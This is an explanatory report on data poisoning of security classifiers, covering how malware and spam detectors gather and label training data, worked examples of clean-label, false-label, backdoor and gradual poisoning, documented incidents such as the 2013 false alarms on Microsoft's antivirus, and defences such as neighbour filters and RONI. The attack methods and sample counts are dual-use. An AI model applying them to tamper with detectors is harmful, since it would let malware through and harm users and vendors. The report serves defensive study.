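# Data poisoning of security classifiers, and the drift monitoring and similarity checks used against it

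## How security classifiers are trained, and where outside samples enter

A security classifier is a trained model that labels files, messages or network traffic as malicious or benign. Antivirus products use these models to block malicious programs before they run, mail providers use them to filter spam, and network operators use them to detect intrusions. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds samples to the training data, or alters samples already in it, so that the trained model makes mistakes. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes attacks that don't change any labels.

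Data poisoning is a particular problem for security classifiers because the people they are meant to catch also supply some of their training data. Malware detectors are the most studied case. Before a Windows program enters a training set, it passes through several points where an outsider can interfere.

### From upload to release

Anyone can upload a file, by hand or by script, to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products at once. The site uses over 70 scanners and blocklists, according to its *How it works*. Both the uploader and the participating antivirus companies see the verdicts, and the companies use them to improve their products. VirusTotal may also share the file itself with paying customers. The service began as an exchange in which users got a free report and antivirus companies got new samples.

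Vendors also draw on data from customers' machines, file exchanges with other security companies, and commercial feeds, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can get files into these sources too. If an outsider gets a file onto enough customers' machines, it enters the vendor's collection, and exchanges pass it on to other companies.

Vendors accept files from strangers because they need so many, according to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is the hard part because it varies so much, with custom builds, old versions and unusual compilers. A vendor can mix in a small set of files that its own staff have vetted, but that set cannot cover all this variety.

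The disk utility needs a label, and most pipelines assign one by counting antivirus verdicts. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 vendors flagged it, and benign only if none did, which they admit makes the dataset rather easy. Joyce and colleagues waited for verdicts to settle. They labelled a file benign if no product detected it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, labelled it malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and excluded the cases in between. The products need to be unrelated because vendors license engines from one another, so five verdicts can come from a single engine.

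Severi and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot choose labels, because an outsider does not control those engines. The attacker can still influence the labels, since a malicious file that every engine misses for long enough enters the training set as benign. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first but that enough products detected later. A vendor that labelled files on the day of upload would have labelled all of them benign. Files that the engines never catch stay among the benign samples, and nobody can count them. Harmless files can also be labelled malicious when engines falsely detect them. Some methods take labels from the classifier's own predictions, which lets a model contaminate its own training, as Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEED*.

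After labelling, software turns each file into a list of numbers, a training algorithm fits the model, and the vendor tests and ships it. Severi and colleagues think security companies are too cautious to give outsiders access to the training software, so in their account an outsider can influence only the data. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes how the product on customers' machines acts on the model's predictions without human approval. The process repeats with each new batch of files.

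### Static and behavioural features

A file's features are the numbers that describe it. Static features come from reading the file without running it. Anderson and Roth defined eight groups of them for the Portable Executable format, the standard format for Windows programs: general facts such as file size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, the file's sections, counts of each byte value, a measure of how random the bytes look, and statistics on readable text. One record in their paper describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions and no digital signature.

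A model needs the same number of features for every file, but the list of imported functions varies in length. Anderson and Roth therefore use hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots, and the slots become the features. Unrelated names sometimes share a slot. Whoever writes a program controls much of what goes into its features. Packing, for instance, compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) note in *Trident* that this changes the static features but not the behaviour.

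Behavioural features come from running the file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records which processes the file starts, which files it creates or deletes, and which system settings it changes. VirusTotal does this automatically with submitted samples. Saul and colleagues argue that behaviour is much harder for an attacker to disguise, because the malware must still do its damage. But Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, in *BODMAS*, point to the resources needed to run every file and to malware that stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. The author of such malware can therefore influence the behavioural features too.

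Saul and colleagues also obtained usable sandbox reports for 87% of the malicious files in the BODMAS dataset but only 53% of the benign ones. In clean-label poisoning, the planted samples carry correct labels and sit among the benign files, where fewer behavioural reports were available.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Many classifiers in this literature are gradient-boosted trees, which consist of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to a file's features until the file reaches an end point, called a leaf, which has a number. The classifier adds the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum *s* into a probability that the file is malicious, 1/(1 + e^−s).

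Take an invented training set of 100 malicious and 100 benign files, and a model with two trees. At the start every file has a sum of 0 and a probability of 0.5. An entropy tree tests whether the file contains a stretch of near-random bytes, as compressed files do. Suppose 80 malicious and 20 benign files are compressed, and the remaining 20 malicious and 80 benign files are not. A standard training rule gives each leaf the value

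Σ(y − p) / Σp(1 − p),

summed over the training files in that leaf, where *y* is 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a benign one, and *p* is the model's current probability for the file. For compressed files this works out as (80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5) / (100 × 0.25) = 1.2. For the others it is −1.2. Every compressed file now has a probability of 0.77.

That makes harmless installers look malicious, because they are compressed too. Training therefore fits another tree to the remaining errors, and this tree tests whether a file has a publisher's digital signature. Suppose 20 compressed files are signed, 15 of them benign, and 50 uncompressed files are signed, 45 of them benign. The same rule gives signed files a score of −1.36 and unsigned files +0.73. The scores for a signed installer then add up to −0.16, which is a 0.46 probability of being malicious, while those for an unsigned compressed file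 add up to 1.93, a probability of 0.87.

Real models shrink each tree's contribution and use many more trees. Joyce and colleagues trained their baseline detector with LightGBM, a widely used program for building boosted trees. Training ran for 500 rounds and added one 64-leaf tree per round.

An outsider can use the same arithmetic to poison the model. If they submit 40 harmless compressed files and the antivirus engines correctly label them benign, the compressed leaf holds 60 benign files and 80 malicious ones, and its value falls from 1.2 to 0.29 (keeping the starting sum at 0). The model becomes more lenient towards compressed malware even though every label is correct. Forty of 240 files is a far larger share than an attacker could supply to a commercial training set. But Severi and colleagues observe that an attacker has more influence where clean data are sparse. If only a few ordinary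 files reach a leaf, a few planted ones can determine its value.

### Why vendors keep retraining, and why nobody checks everything

A vendor could keep out outsiders' samples by freezing the training set, but its detector would become outdated. Malware authors keep rewriting their programs, and thousands of software companies release benign programs unlike earlier ones. Kaspersky names both as causes of falling detection rates. Drift is the general term for a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and labels.

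Yang and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on each month from October 2019 to September 2020. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The model scored 98.62% on held-out files from the old data. It scored lower in every newer month, but the decline was not steady. Its best newer month was June 2020, at 97.76%, and its worst was September 2020, at 92.14%.

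Joyce and colleagues found that their detector's performance dropped little in the first 12 weeks after training. It had more trouble with malware families absent from the training data. On 2,709 files from 75 such families, its area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.90, compared with more than 0.99 on the ordinary test set. Part of that drop occurred because the test also included 303,000 benign files, and so small a share of malicious files lowers this score even if the model is no worse at telling files apart.

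Saul and colleagues think a vendor can avoid much of the retraining. Their Trident system combines boosted trees with behavioural rules and the verdicts of a large language model. It held an F1 of 0.975 across a year of BODMAS data, while a static classifier fell from 0.975 to 0.91. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came out years after those files first circulated, which may have inflated Trident's score. With monthly updates, the static classifier averaged an F1 of 0.978, compared with Trident's 0.982.

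New files arrive faster than people can read them. Saul and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft report of 4.5 million new malware files blocked every day. Amalapuram and colleagues estimate that an analyst can handle about 80 samples a day. At that rate, Microsoft's daily count would require about 56,000 analysts, not including those needed to review benign files. The usual compromise is active learning, in which analysts label a small selection of files, often those least like the training data, and the model retrains on them. Analysts are therefore unlikely to see a planted file that looks ordinary.

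### What attackers want, and what they know

Poisoning changes the model itself, whereas evasion alters an input to fool a finished model. According to Saul and colleagues, malware developers routinely practice evasion by uploading drafts to VirusTotal, studying the verdicts and revising until no engine flags them. Because the model hasn't changed, they must repeat this work for the next program. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is a learned error that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker plants samples containing the trigger before training, then puts the same trigger into malware after the model is released. Severi and colleagues estimate that this takes more effort at the outset than evasion but can then work for many different malicious files.

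An attacker may want to get a single program past the detector or, with a backdoor, any program that carries the trigger. In both cases, the attacker benefits from leaving the model's other behavior unchanged, because the vendor then has no reason to investigate. An attempt to degrade the whole model is easier to detect, since routine tests show a general loss of accuracy and the vendor can withhold the update.

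Other attackers may want a false alarm. For example, a company could try to get the detector to label a rival's legitimate program as malicious, so that antivirus products block or delete it. Severi and colleagues don't consider this aim, because their attacker always wants malware to pass for benign software. It still matters, because Kaspersky warns that even one false alarm in a million benign files can have serious consequences for users.

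Severi and colleagues also grade attackers by their knowledge and control. The strongest can change the training data almost freely, but not the labels. This attacker serves as the worst case for defenders to plan against. Weaker attackers see only part of the training set, have limited access to the target model, or do not know what type of model it is. In a separate scenario, the attacker must keep the program working, so they can alter only certain features, within certain ranges.

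An attacker without access to the vendor's model or training data can still train a substitute model on whatever data they have, work out which samples would mislead it, and rely on the vendor's model having learned similar patterns. Public research has made substitutes easier to build. Anderson and Roth released their feature-extraction code and a trained baseline, and Joyce and colleagues added code for collecting and labelling files. How well the attack works depends on how closely the attacker's data resemble the vendor's.

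### Datasets and measures

Vendors rarely publish their training data, so most experiments on poisoning rely on a few public collections.

| Dataset | Contents | Period | Features per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | Windows programs: 600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled for training, 200,000 for testing | Up to 2018 | 2,381 |
| EMBER 2024 | 3,238,315 files in six formats, including 64-bit Windows programs (Win64) | September 2023 to December 2024 | 2,568 for Windows programs |
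| BODMAS | 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs | Malware from August 2019 to September 2020 | 2,381 |
| AndroZoo | 27,429,858 Android apps as of June 2026 | Still growing | Researchers extract their own |

The EMBER collections contain features and labels but not the programs themselves, largely because copyright prevents researchers from sharing benign software. BODMAS uses the EMBER 2018 feature format, according to the *BODMAS Malware Dataset* page, so researchers can train on one collection and test on the other. AndroZoo collects apps from Google Play and other sources and scans them with tens of antivirus products.

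Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, worked with EMBER 2018 and the Win64 part of EMBER 2024. They changed numbers in the feature lists without building altered programs, so a successful attack in their experiments doesn't show whether a working file could carry the same values. They also count 240,000 files in the Win64 test set, exactly twice the figure that Joyce and colleagues published.

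The poison rate is the share of the training set, or of a stated part of it, that the attacker supplied. Utomo and colleagues trained on 120,000 EMBER 2018 files, half of them benign, so a poison rate of one per cent would mean 1,200 files if measured against the whole set but 600 if measured against the benign half.

Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test samples that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Studies differ in what they count. Utomo and colleagues count malicious files with the trigger that a clean model detects but the poisoned model classifies as benign. Suppose 1,000 malicious files carry the trigger, the poisoned model passes 810 of them, and a clean model would have missed 50 of those anyway. Their rate is then 76%. Counting every file that the poisoned model passed would give 81%, because it would include the 50 that the clean model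 also missed.

The corresponding figure for defences is poison recall, the share of poisoned samples that a filter removes before training. A filter could reach 100% by deleting the entire training set, so poison recall means little without the number of clean files the filter also removed.

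## Recorded cases of tampered training data

Researchers who plant poisoned samples themselves can calculate the poison rate and train a clean model for comparison. A company under real attack can do neither. In the best-known incidents, outsiders planted misleading files or false reports, and in one case customers' antivirus products then blocked harmless programs. None of these incidents has a published measurement of how a trained model changed.

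### Clean files made to look malicious

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a file utility. Jia and Batchelder reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013) that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Both worked at Microsoft, so this is the company's own account. They traced the error to hundreds of harmless files that someone had altered and submitted a day earlier. The files contained fragments of the detection patterns that Microsoft and other vendors use to recognise known malware.

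*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, a set of conference slides by Batchelder and Jia (2013), describes how the error spread. The sender uploaded the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Many vendors created detections for them and passed them on to other companies. Microsoft's automated system took the files for disguised malware and generated a new detection pattern from the harmless part of the code, so the pattern also matched the untouched originals. A partner company copied the pattern and made the same mistake.

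Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April, none of which they had seen in ordinary use. A second wave, which began on 29 April, consisted of about 2,000 junk files rather than altered copies of real programs. One nearly caused another false alarm because a harmless program matched the same loose detection pattern. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, giving vendors another reason to detect them.

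Batchelder and Jia mark the sender's goals as "assumed". The first wave looked to them like a search for holes in the automation, and the second like a search for weak detection patterns. They also checked three months of records for signs that someone had already used Microsoft's product against a chosen program, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

This is the only case with documented harm to users, but the harm came through automatically generated detection patterns, and Batchelder and Jia don't identify a trained classifier that changed. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky white paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, cites the case as an example of label poisoning, which is poisoning with samples whose labels are wrong. That describes the data fairly, since harmless files had acquired malicious verdicts and a model trained on those verdicts would have learned from false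 labels. However, the paper offers no evidence that any particular model learned from them.

Microsoft then added an automatic check for altered clean files and required an exact match for the weak type of pattern. It also wanted companies that share samples to attest to where they got them.

### Copied verdicts and the accusation against Kaspersky

The false detections could spread because vendors relied on one another's verdicts. Kaspersky had publicised an experiment on this in January 2010. VirusTotal received ten harmless files, along with Kaspersky's verdict that they were malicious. Menn (2015) reports in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters investigation, that as many as 14 companies had declared the files dangerous within a week and a half. Menn writes that Kaspersky made the files, while the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes them to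 a German computer magazine.

Boris Sharov, the head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov took this as proof of copying, since Dr.Web had never flagged the files. But the first seven products made the mistake without prompting from Dr.Web, so some of the later ones may also have made it independently.

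Both tests matter for anyone who labels training data by counting verdicts. Counting only unrelated products, as Joyce and colleagues did, doesn't by itself correct for companies that run separate engines but copy each other's verdicts.

Menn's main claim came from two anonymous former employees, who said that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said engineers spent weeks or months studying competitors' software, then inserted bad code into common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his work.

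Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself. It said that in November 2012 an unknown party manipulated its systems into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit.

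The evidence for the attacks is stronger than the evidence for the accusation. A former AVG executive told Reuters that his company received waves of doctored samples about four times a year for four years, until early 2013. The waves stopped after AVG built filters for them. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions, and its chief operating officer suspected that skilled malware writers were playing a prank on the industry.

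### A 2026 test of false labels

Antivirus engines can still flag harmless files that have been altered to look malicious. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues took harmless Android apps and added to each a tiny file that antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. The file sat among the app's resources, such as images and layouts, and did nothing when the app ran. They call this label spoofing, because the attacker gets the antivirus engines to assign the false label. They believe they are the first to identify the tactic, although Batchelder and Jia described very similar files in 2013.

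Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 of the 62 engines detecting each app (the paper's introduction gives 20). Adding a file means rebuilding the app, which might itself look suspicious, so the researchers also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had rebuilt without the extra file. No engine flagged any of those, so the added file caused the detections.

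The labelling rule determines whether such an app enters a training set as malware. Joyce and colleagues used a threshold of five detections, which thirteen would meet if enough of the engines were unrelated. Anderson and Roth's stricter rule would have left these apps out.

Lan and colleagues only simulated the next step, because they didn't want to pollute VirusTotal further. They took a dataset of about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and relabelled some of the benign training apps as malware. The models used permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses as features. The table gives the percentage of malware each model caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of benign apps. The poison rates are shares of the whole training set, as the paper's counts show (328 apps at 1%), although the paper describes them as shares of the benign apps.

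| Model | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Linear model | 92.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 57.3 |
| Neural network | 90.3 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 46.7 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that 1% of poisoned samples can make a detector unusable. That is too strong for boosted trees, which lost half a percentage point. The neural network did worse at a stricter threshold, with false alarms on 0.1% of benign apps, where its detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. Both figures have a standard deviation of 13.5 points across ten repetitions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

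Another simulation targeted a single app, TikTok. The researchers added slightly altered copies of its feature list to the training data, all labelled malicious. At the 1% threshold, five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, made the boosted trees misclassify TikTok in every repetition. At the 0.1% threshold, five copies never worked, and 100 copies worked in 80% of repetitions. A commercial detector would probably use a much stricter threshold, so five copies might not be enough against it. The copies were also lists of numbers rather than working apps.

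Lan and colleagues tried to remove the copies with a filter that compares each sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours. With 100 copies in the training data, the attack on boosted trees still succeeded every time at the 1% threshold, probably because the copies lie close together, so each one's neighbours carry the same false label. At the 0.1% threshold, a version of the filter that checked 11 neighbours stopped the attack, but the share of malware caught fell from 86.8% to 69.3%.

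They suggest including resource files among the features, so that the added file at least appears in the model's input. Vendors could also recognise some legitimate apps by their developers' digital signatures, which an attacker invalidates by altering the app.

### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples of it within a short time. The GitHub contributor keithmanville (2020) gave an early public account in *added VirusTotal case-study*, which added the case to a shared list of attacks on machine learning and credited McAfee's Christiaan Beek.

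The samples had equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. All of them had the same compile time, the recorded moment when a program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had produced the variants from one ransomware file, using a program that automatically rewrites code. The identical compile times fit that explanation well, because versions built separately would normally have different compile times.

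Several vendors labelled the variants as members of the family, even though many could not run. It is unclear how many, because Keithmanville writes in one place that the variants would not always run and in another that most of them won't. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a later entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the milder wording and adds no measurements.

Keithmanville also states that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify this family. This could well have happened, because dozens of near-copies would give one file's features extra weight in training. But neither entry contains the number of samples, the name of an affected vendor or a test of any model. A vendor might also have used similarity hashes to group the near-copies and discard most of them before training.

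The uploader's motive is also unknown. A malware developer who used a code-rewriting program to test drafts against the engines would have left much the same traces without intending to change any model.

### Spam reported as legitimate mail

Spam filters are easier to feed with false labels because mail providers ask users to supply the labels. In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a spammer it had already sued in 2003, along with several other people and companies. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), the head of Microsoft's safety services, alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand.

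Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* reports that the reporting programs the defendants allegedly abused helped Microsoft tune its SmartScreen spam filter. An associate of Mizhen disputed that the messages were spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). Even if all the allegations are true, they establish an attempt to mislead the filter but not how much the filter changed.

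Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups used the same tactic against Gmail, regularly reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein worked on the company's defences, but he gives no figure for the share of training data that the false reports made up, and he does not claim that Gmail let more spam through as a result. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so a shift in one classifier might not have been enough to get the messages delivered.

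Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who submit many reports. Either measure would stop a small group of accounts from dominating the data. Both would help much less against an attacker with millions of accounts, as in the Hotmail allegations, because each account would need to send only a few reports.

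## Poisoning with false labels or misleading samples, without a trigger

The spammers who reported their own mail as "not spam" supplied both the message and its false label. Most outsiders can supply only the sample, so they must either get the defender's own engine to label it wrongly or find correctly labelled samples that still mislead the model. Any of these methods can make the model misclassify a chosen file without changing that file, whereas a backdoor works only on files that carry its trigger.

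### False labels inserted directly

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database. An intruder inside the company's network might be able to. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) assumed an intruder with full access to the server that stores the training data, but not to the detector. The intruder wanted the detector to miss a new variant of botnet malware, which puts infected machines under an outsider's control.

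The researchers took records of botnet traffic and slightly increased the duration, byte count and packet count of each connection to imitate a new variant. They then added some of these records to the training data with the label "benign". Three types of model detected the variant reasonably well before retraining and significantly worse afterwards. But the researchers took the poisoned records from the same set they used for testing, so the result mostly confirms that models reproduce the labels in their training data.

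Apruzzese and colleagues propose defending the training data by storing it in a disguised form. For example, the company could double each connection's duration and divide its byte count by ten before storage, then reverse both steps before training. If an intruder writes a record of 2 seconds and 240 bytes straight into the database, the model receives 1 second and 2,400 bytes, which no longer resembles the malware. The disguise made the attack much less severe in their tests. It fails if the intruder notices it, and an intruder who can read the whole database might do so by comparing the records with ordinary traffic. A cryptographic signature on each record would work even if the intruder knew about it, as long as the company kept the signing key on another machine.

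### False labels from the defender's own engine

In the label-spoofing experiments by Lan and colleagues, antivirus engines labelled harmless apps as malicious. The opposite mistake, labelling an altered malicious file as benign, is more useful to a malware author.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, simulated this with existing tools that alter malicious Windows programs until a target detector classifies them as benign. The tools are meant to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged. Košťál and Jureček added the altered files to the training data of a new boosted-tree model that used EMBER features. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and the share of altered files with a false benign label from none to all. This share represents how often a labelling engine would mislabel as benign the files that had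 evaded a different detector.

On a dataset of 17 malware families, the clean model missed 26.1% of the altered test files. A model trained on data in which 0.5% of the files were altered and falsely labeled missed 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.9960 for both models, so testing on ordinary files would not have revealed the problem.

However, the clean model was weak. Košťál and Jureček attribute its high F1 to a lack of variety in the data, and it caught only 27.5% of the malware in their second, more varied dataset. A clean model trained on that second dataset already missed 72.9% of the altered files, so poisoning had less room to increase the miss rate. The same tools also produced the poison and the test files, so the experiment shows that poisoning can help malware altered with those tools evade detection, but not how easily an attacker could protect one particular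 program.

The 92.8% figure also assumes that the labelling engine mistakes every altered file for a benign one, which may be unrealistic. If the clean models had labelled the new files, the first would have mislabelled about 26% of them and the second about 73%.

With the first dataset, the altered files increased the miss rate at every poison rate when 20% or more of them had false labels. When 10% or fewer had false labels, they almost always reduced the miss rate, because the model learned to recognise altered malware. For the second dataset, the turning point was around 20% to 30%. Most of the leading antivirus products resisted the altered files fairly well, so a vendor that takes labels from those products might even benefit from receiving them. A vendor whose classifier labels its own training data is at much greater risk.

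### Correctly labelled samples near a target

An attacker can also move a model's boundary with samples whose labels are all correct. For example, a detector might measure one feature of each file and classify the file by whether its value is closer to the benign mean or the malicious mean. The training set has 100 benign samples with a mean of 2, and the malicious mean is fixed at 8. The boundary is halfway between the means, at 5, so the detector catches a malicious file with a value of 5.5.

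The attacker now submits *n* harmless files with a value of 4.5. The new benign mean is

(100 × 2 + 4.5*n*) / (100 + *n*).

The boundary moves past 5.5 when the benign mean exceeds 3, which requires at least 67 files. With 67, the mean is 3.003 and the boundary is 5.5015, so the detector lets the target through.

Every planted file is harmless, and the old detector would have classified each one as benign. A vendor who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. An attacker who used false labels would need fewer samples. Either 41 copies of the target or 21 malicious files at 8, all labelled benign, would have the same effect. In each case, the detector also starts to miss any other malicious files between 5 and 5.5, which makes the attack easier to notice.

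Some attacks with correct labels affect far more than one target. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns which words indicate spam. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The filter trains on it, correctly labeled as spam, and then counts those words against legitimate mail. Control over 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports that such an attack led the filter to misclassify 40% of legitimate mail. Users would notice that quickly, but a narrower version stopped victims from receiving specific emails, and they might never notice those were missing.

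### StingRay

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) developed StingRay, an early automated attack of this kind, in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. Its poison samples had to have correct labels, resemble ordinary training data, and do little damage to the model's other predictions.

StingRay starts with a sample that resembles the target and already has the label the attacker wants. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, for example, it takes a similar harmless app and adds a few of the malicious app's features, such as its permissions. It tests each new sample on the attacker's own copy of the model and discards any that do too much damage. It continues until the copy misclassifies the target or the attacker reaches a limit on the number of samples. The attacker abandons the attempt if the copy's overall performance has fallen too far.

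Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on four systems. The Android detector was their reconstruction of Drebin, a published linear model, and they limited the attack on it to 425 poison samples, or 0.5% of the training set. In the results below, the attacker knows everything about the victim's model and data. The last column gives the poisoned model's accuracy or F1 as a share of the clean model's.

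| System | Model | Average number of poison samples | Successful attacks | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Neural network | 16 | 70% | 97% |
| Android malware detector | Linear model | 77 | 50% | 99% |
| Predictor of which software flaws attackers will exploit | Linear model | 7 | 6% | 100% |
| Predictor of data breaches at organisations | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 18 | 34% | 98% |

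In the last two systems, the attacker cannot add training samples and must change the features of existing ones. For example, the attacker could post tweets about software flaws that nobody has exploited, or get organisations with no known breach onto blocklists. The attack on the flaw predictor rarely worked because many of the predictor's features came from public databases that the attacker could not change. Similarly, 63% of attacks on the breach predictor succeeded in one scenario, but only 5% did when the attacker could influence fewer features.

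Suciu and colleagues also tested whether antivirus engines would still label the planted apps benign. They submitted 19,632 altered apps to VirusTotal. The engines gave malicious verdicts for 7,785 of them, probably because they had begun to detect the original apps after the Drebin dataset was labelled. Of the other 11,847, 89% kept their benign label. An attacker could get close to 89% overall by starting with apps that the engines currently label clean. But the researchers altered only the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and limiting StingRay to manifest features reduced its success rate from 50% to 32%.

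#### The FAIL model of attacker knowledge

FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. The first three describe how much the attacker knows about the model's inputs, its training method and its training samples. Leverage means the features the attacker can change. Suciu and colleagues weakened the attacker in each respect and measured how often StingRay still succeeded against the Android detector.

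| Attacker's limitation | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 33% |
| Has 10% of the victim's training apps | 27% |
| Has only 8,514 apps from other sources | 21% |
| Has only 43,865 apps from other sources | 29% |
| Can change only the manifest features | 32% |

Hiding features from the attacker reduced the success rate most. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, 79% of the attacks worked on the attacker's copy of the classifier, but only 3% worked on the real one. A vendor that uses only the public EMBER features lacks this protection and would need to add features of its own. Hiding the training apps helps less, since an attacker who collects enough other apps still succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

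#### Defences against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested two existing defences and a variant of their own. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains models with and without each sample and discards samples that noticeably reduce accuracy. RONI often ran out of time on the Android data, so they compared the defences on 97 successful attacks for which it finished. It stopped none of them, because each StingRay sample does little damage by itself.

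Their variant measures each sample's effect on the target instead, and it stopped 15% of the attacks. The defender must already know which file the model misclassified, so the variant is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

The other existing defence, Micromodels, trains small models on different periods of the data, which then vote on whether each training sample is suspicious. It rejected the entire Android training set, but for the breach predictor it stopped 55% of the attacks while the model retained 91% of its performance. The researchers' conclusion that existing defences are "easily bypassed" is therefore too strong for the breach predictor.

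### Gradual poisoning over several retraining rounds

Micromodels relies on attacks being short enough to affect only a few of the small models. With regular retraining, an attacker can spread the poison over several rounds. Each slightly poisoned model may then accept samples that the previous one would have rejected.

Return to the detector with one feature, and suppose the vendor accepts new benign samples only if the current model also classifies them as benign. The attacker wants to get a malicious file at 6.5 through. In a single round, every planted file must be below 5, so the benign mean stays below 5 and the boundary stays below 6.5, however many files the attacker submits. Three rounds are enough, though:

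| Round | Files planted | Their value | New benign mean | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.9 | 3.45 | 5.73 |
| 2 | 200 | 5.7 | 4.58 | 6.29 |
| 3 | 400 | 6.2 | 5.39 | 6.69 |

The attacker doubles the number of files each time because all the earlier data stay in the training set and limit how far new files can move the mean. If a vendor drops old samples to keep up with drift, the attacker needs fewer files.

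In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual poisoning of a detector of traffic floods across a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. It treats the four main directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them. The researchers assumed that the detector is retrained each week on the previous week's data, excluding anything it had flagged.

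The attacker adds extra traffic along the route they plan to flood later. This increases the variation on that route, so the retrained detector treats surges there as normal. In a gradual attack, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increases the extra traffic a little each week.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), gives results from Abilene, a US backbone network. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. When the attacker poisoned a single week's data, adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker increased traffic by 5% from week to week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. If these increases compound, traffic ends up about 16% above its starting level.

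These percentages don't carry over directly to malware detectors. The network detector needs no labels and treats whatever it doesn't flag as normal, whereas a malware author also has to get each planted file past the labelling engines. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a theoretical study of a detector that measures distance from an average, found that poisoning is effective when the attacker is unrestricted. When the attacker is constrained, for example by limited control over the traffic, a defender can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

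Using more principal components did not protect the network detector. Rubinstein and colleagues had more success with a measure of variation based on medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. They report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting detector and that, without poisoning, it performed about as well as the original. But an attacker who controls most of the measurements could still shift the median.

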